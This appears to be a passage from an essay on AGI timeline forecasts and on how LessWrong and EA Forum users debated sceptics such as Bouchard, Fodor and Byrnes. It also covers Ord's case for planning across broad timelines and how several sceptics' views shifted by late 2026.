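Forecasters also influence one another and read the same reports. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project also sharply shortened its forecasts that month. If both groups were reacting to the same evidence that AI is speeding up research, the second revision adds little to the first.

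Picking predictions after the fact can make either side look foolish. Bouchard chose predictions by Hinton and Amodei, and Todd could choose LeCun's claim about GPT-5000. *AI 2027* may also get attention partly because it did well, and with enough scenarios published, one was likely to come close. The forecasts Todd registered with LEAP in August 2025 are better evidence than the ones he selected from other people, because the panel fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. Three of his forecasts fell within his stated range, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

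A good record of forecasting benchmark scores also doesn't necessarily carry over to AGI. Predicting a score a year ahead is mostly a matter of deciding whether a trend will continue, whereas predicting AGI requires judging whether the tests leave out something essential, which the two sides dispute. Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research would be a closer test. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic doesn't settle that question, but it makes 8% look low.

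None of the main AGI forecasts has reached its deadline, and when they do, the results will not test the two sides equally. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of AGI by the end of 2032 and another gives 40%. If AGI arrives by then, the second will have given that outcome 400 times the probability the first did. If it doesn't, the first will have given that outcome 99.9% and the second 60%, a ratio of less than 1.7. Several more years without AGI would therefore be only weak evidence that the first was the better forecaster.

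## How the AI safety community has received the sceptical case

People who work on AI safety have to decide how seriously to take the sceptics before any of the predicted dates for AGI arrive. They do much of their arguing on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where readers comment and vote on posts. These responses don't reliably measure the community's opinion, because only people who care about a post respond to it, an established user's vote counts for more than a newcomer's, and some readers vote for arguments they think are good but wrong.

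### LessWrong and *A Bear Case*

In March 2025 Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* on LessWrong, predicting that language models would remain useful tools and not become AGI. The site's editors promoted it to all their readers. The editor who announced this called it one of the best bear cases (arguments for expecting less than most people do) and thought its detailed predictions would be interesting to reread in two years. The editors evidently highly valued Ruthenis's willingness to make checkable predictions, whether or not they agreed.

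Commenters disputed the post in detail. One, who was more optimistic about the models, questioned Ruthenis until they agreed on their exact point of disagreement, which was whether the models were gaining a general ability to stay on track during long tasks or whether each generation could only go a little longer before losing track.

Another dispute was about whether progress comes in jumps. Ruthenis said that nobody had invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. Others replied that the transformer built on earlier work. Researchers had introduced attention, its central mechanism, three years earlier, and an older type of network also improved smoothly with scale. That is good evidence that the last big advance was gradual, but the next one could be different.

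Several readers wanted firmer commitments. One asked for probabilities, and another for the easiest problem that Ruthenis was 95% confident AI would not solve by the end of 2025. A third pointed out that passing the tests models still failed would take something close to AGI, so anyone who waited for a model to pass them might not know that AGI was coming until the last moment.

Ruthenis also suggested that some people overrate language models because they badly want them to be a big deal, while others fear AGI and try so hard to avoid comforting beliefs that they fall for hype. A commenter replied that even more people want the models to be a smaller deal. Both sides can offer such psychological explanations, so they don't help to decide who is right. Ruthenis admitted to nagging doubts that he was fooling himself. A reader later asked whether he still stood by the post, saying that most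 of it now seemed to point in the wrong direction.

### Fodor's criticism of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*

MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) that AI would probably bring very rapid technological progress even if developers soon stopped adding computing power. William MacAskill is a co-founder of effective altruism. Later that year James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, criticised the paper on the EA Forum.

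The paper's central comparison is that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. It estimates that AI's grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%, which gives a ratio of 600. Fodor objected that the AI figure includes better hardware and software, whereas the human figure only counts people, who also get better tools every year. He was right, but the gap would still be large after correcting for this. If better tools made each researcher 6% more productive every year, human research would grow by about 10% a year, and AI's labour would still grow 240 times as fast.

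It matters more whether the 25-fold growth can continue. Fodor pointed out that its causes depend on one another. If algorithms stop improving, for example, investors will probably spend less on chips. He thought progress might already be slowing, as it does in many technologies. He cited OpenAI's plan to withdraw GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model, from its API only months after releasing it.

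Fodor also objected to how the paper used test scores. By his account, it predicted that within five years models would surpass the best human researchers in basically every important cognitive domain, and based this on a few tests of science questions and programming. Psychologists check whether a test predicts performance on other tasks before they use it to judge someone's ability. Fodor said researchers had done much less of this for AI benchmarks, and when they had, they often found that the skills did not carry over to other tasks.

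One of the paper's authors replied, thanking Fodor and agreeing that GPT-4.5 was disappointing, that AGI by a date such as 2030 looked less likely than it had six months or a year before, and that benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real work. He added another reason for caution, that speeding up part of a researcher's work helps little if the slower parts stay the same.

But he defended extrapolating the trends. The computing power used in pretraining had grown about a hundred-million-fold since the transformer, and performance had improved predictably over much of that range. Someone who knew only this should not expect the trend to break at the next step. He also said that if he had listed a wide range of mental tasks before seeing any language model, he would expect the best models to do well on most of them.

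He denied that the paper predicted AGI by 2030, but this seems to conflict with the five-year claim that Fodor quoted. He thought it plausible, but not overwhelmingly likely, that AI would greatly speed up technological progress once it contributed as much to research as people do.

Both men took GPT-4.5 as a sign that progress might be slowing, but it sped up. Fodor also wrote that he knew of no case in which language models had significantly accelerated any part of science, a claim that the mathematical results of 2026 have made out of date. His question about what the tests measure is still a good one, because models that do extremely well on checkable problems remain much worse at messy work.

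### The charge of insularity

Bouchard made the harshest complaint about how the community treats sceptics. In a forum post in April 2025, she called the people who promote near-term AGI insular, intolerant of disagreement and closed even to gentle criticism. She described them as repeatedly telling each other shorter timelines, from ten years to five, three and two.

Byrnes, who also doubts that language models will become AGI, replied with a report from a recent conference. Practically all of the couple of dozen AI safety researchers he talked to there asked why he held this view, and he got tired of explaining it. Most understood his argument immediately and had objections ready. But some newcomers had never considered that language models might not lead to AGI, or that AI research includes anything besides language models.

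Bouchard asked how a healthy community could produce people who had never encountered such a common view. Their unfamiliarity with it is the best evidence for her charge, though newcomers to any field have gaps in their knowledge, and these newcomers had clearly begun to fill theirs by talking to Byrnes.

The community has engaged with criticism on the forum. The April post drew 54 comments, some of which persuaded Bouchard to rewrite a confusing passage about the speed of progress. Her October post, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, led to a long debate with Byrnes. The table shows how readers scored that post, Byrnes's reply and some other items on the forum.

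| Item | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | March 2025 | 120 |
| *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard) | October 2025 | 24 |
| Byrnes's reply to that post | October 2025 | 71 |
| *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* | November 2025 | 8 |
| *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* | December 2025 | 39 |

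Readers liked Byrnes's reply more than the post, but he was not defending the majority view. He skipped most of the post because he agreed that language models would not become AGI. He objected only to her confidence that nothing else could become AGI within seven years, and said he would not have replied if she had put the chance at under 20% instead of under 0.1%.

Bouchard conceded that it was fair to complain that she had given no argument for this, and said she was relying on intuition from watching AI progress. She pointed out that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was invented in 1970, about four decades before the image-recognition network AlexNet succeeded in 2012. Byrnes countered with the example of Wilbur Wright, who achieved powered flight two years after guessing it was 50 years away. Such different examples are a reason to be less confident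 in any particular estimate.

Byrnes also asked how Bouchard could tell people who only pretend to listen from people who listen and still disagree. She answered that there was no completely impartial way. This is a serious problem for her charge, because if even a detailed reply can count as pretence, no discussion could prove her wrong. A more informative test would be whether criticism changes what people do, and there Byrnes's account partly supports her. Researchers told him there was a 10% or 20% chance that AGI would come from a different kind of AI, but mostly thought and talked as if it wouldn't. He admitted doing something similar.

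Both sides were sometimes rude. In the April discussion, one user called Bouchard's list of test scores disingenuous, and someone answered LeCun's views with a video mocking him. In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard blamed the community's poor reasoning on LessWrong, which she said existed to disable people's critical faculties. A reader who had been in Oxford when effective altruism began there thought the movement's interest in AI owed more to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another reader objected that the history of a belief can't show whether it is true.

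Readers may downvote an argument because they find it weak, so low scores alone don't show that a community is intolerant. A list of tips for clear writing that Bouchard posted in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a thread she began in 2023, scored 49, so readers were not voting against everything she wrote. But downvotes can also limit what people can say. One sceptical commenter on the forum reported being unable to answer objections in another thread because of downvotes.

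Some people who share the AI safety community's worries find it insular. Transformer published an essay about this insularity, and a reader who agreed with it added that AI safety researchers communicate badly with outsiders, relying on technical papers and abstract calculations about billions of future lives. Poor communication with the public doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers dismiss their critics.

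### Why some doubters don't press the point

Forum debates probably make doubts about language models look rarer than they are, because some doubters prefer not to argue. When a reader asked Byrnes to explain why language models won't reach AGI, he said he was generally not very enthusiastic about making that argument, and gave a different reason for each of two audiences.

Byrnes would rather not convince people that they are working on the wrong approach if they want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and don't worry about the danger. Doing so could lead talented people to look for the approach he thinks would work, and he expects that approach to be extremely dangerous.

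Byrnes considers it sensible for others to prepare for the possibility that language models become dangerous, because he isn't certain he is right and very few people are doing so. He would feel bad about persuading any of them to stop.

His reasons make sense given his beliefs. But if the people with the best arguments against language models keep those arguments short or private, others can't check them, and newcomers are more likely to assume that everyone concerned about AI expects AGI to come from language models.

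### Whether to plan for early AGI

People who agree that the date is uncertain still disagree about what to work on. In 2026 Toby Ord argued for planning with "broad timelines", a probability distribution spanning a few years to many decades. His own median for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, was 2038. He gave an 80% chance that it would arrive in 3 to 100 years.

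Ord recommends that governments and universities prepare more for an early arrival of transformative AI. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety neglect projects that need five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. A book takes about five years to have much influence. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, a book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also warns against plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, who may no longer matter in 2035.

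One commenter accepted most of this but still thought that most people should concentrate on short timelines. If AGI arrives soon, they argued, the world will look much as it does now, so planning is easier. The danger will also be greater, because people will have had less time to prepare. They gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and expected work aimed at that case to remain useful if it took longer.

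A simple calculation shows how much depends on these judgements. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives early. Suppose a long-term project is worth 1 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. Urgent work is worth *L* if AI arrives early and *t* if it arrives late. Urgent work is then the better choice when

*L* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) ÷ *p*

At Ord's one in five, if urgent work is useless when AI arrives late, *L* must be more than 4 for urgent work to be the better choice. If urgent work would still have half the value of the long-term project in that case, *L* need only be more than 2. At the commenter's 50%, the thresholds are 1 and 0.5. Someone who thinks urgent work has three times the leverage could therefore favour either urgent or long-term work, depending on which views from this discussion they accept.

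The calculation applies to one person choosing one project. A community should usually divide its effort, because the hundredth person on an urgent problem adds less than the first. Another commenter doubted that the community was preparing for early AI in the right way. The commenter thought that too few people were trying to delay it, and that almost nobody studying problems other than alignment had asked how to solve them if AI arrived soon.

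### How small a probability is enough

A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how near AGI is, but argued that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade would justify the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year they devote to it. In the survey of AI researchers, 76% thought current approaches unlikely to produce AGI. Most of them might still put the chance at 10% or more, but the survey doesn't show whether they do.

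Byrnes also considers a 10% or even a 1% chance of catastrophe enough reason to prepare, and sometimes a lower one. He gives the example of a heater, which people keep away from curtains even though it isn't certain to burn the house down.

Others replied that the probability alone doesn't settle the matter. Money spent on AI safety can't go to preventing nuclear war, which may be a better use of it if AGI is likely to take many decades. Some AI safety proposals could also do harm, as a pause in AI development would if it stopped systems that would have helped medical researchers and never become dangerous. This is a good argument for judging each proposal separately. Research into how to test models for deception needs much less justification than a worldwide ban that governments enforce by military means.

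Another sceptic on the forum argued that preparing too early is a waste, because six months of study when robots do 1% of the economy's work will teach people more than five years of study would today. The argument depends on AI spreading slowly enough to leave those six months, and it fails if Byrnes is right that superintelligence could follow within two years of the first impressive results. Byrnes has tried to prepare for that case by analysing the safety of the AI design that LeCun proposed in 2022, and thinks he may be the only person working on it.

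Bouchard said that the October post was only about when AGI will arrive, and that how early to start preparing is a separate question. That is right in principle, since someone could expect AGI in 2080 and still want to begin now. But all else being equal, work that is useful only if AGI arrives by 2032 is worth a hundredth as much if the probability of that is 0.1% as it is at 10%, so someone who accepts Bouchard's number has good reason to give that work low priority.

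### Opinion in late 2026

By November 2026 some sceptics had given up the claim that AI progress was about to stall. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible scepticism. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do anything people can. But they doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world shortly afterwards. One reason is that extremely dramatic predictions rarely come true and therefore require unusually strong evidence.

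Williams is broadly sympathetic to this view but thinks it has limits. He knows of no decisive argument against superintelligence arriving soon, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that it may, and that governments should take the possibility seriously. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only how fast and how far AI will go. That is a large concession, but two people who agree about the direction would still give a government very different advice if one expected AI to take over most research in 2028 and the other in 2060.

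In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), the programmer George Hotz recalls that only a few model generations earlier he expected progress from current methods to level off soon, because a model trained on mediocre data would itself be mediocre. He now calls that reasoning dumb. He says the OpenAI model he calls Astra 6.2 often writes short pieces of code better than he does, and another new model is the first to beat him at programming graphics chips.

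Hotz also thinks language models have much room to improve because people learn from far less data, a gap that sceptics treat as a sign that the models lack something essential. He says he now takes AI safety more seriously, though he still thinks it unlikely that anyone will use AI to wipe everyone else out. He would support a pause if someone could arrange it by magic, but fears that a real one would concentrate power. Since he was a teenager, Hotz had expected machines to surpass people eventually, so he changed his mind only about the pace, which is a smaller step than a sceptic about AGI would have to take.

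Chollet and Patel have also moved their forecasts earlier. Byrnes has withdrawn his claim that language models would plateau, but not his view that they will never become AGI.

Bouchard's view has changed less. In *Invitation for bets*, she offered to bet against language models automating any significant amount of work in the near term, and in July 2026 she added that the offer was still open. The mathematical breakthroughs of the autumn and METR's report on Anthropic came later, but neither would settle the bet, because they concern proofs and AI research rather than ordinary work.
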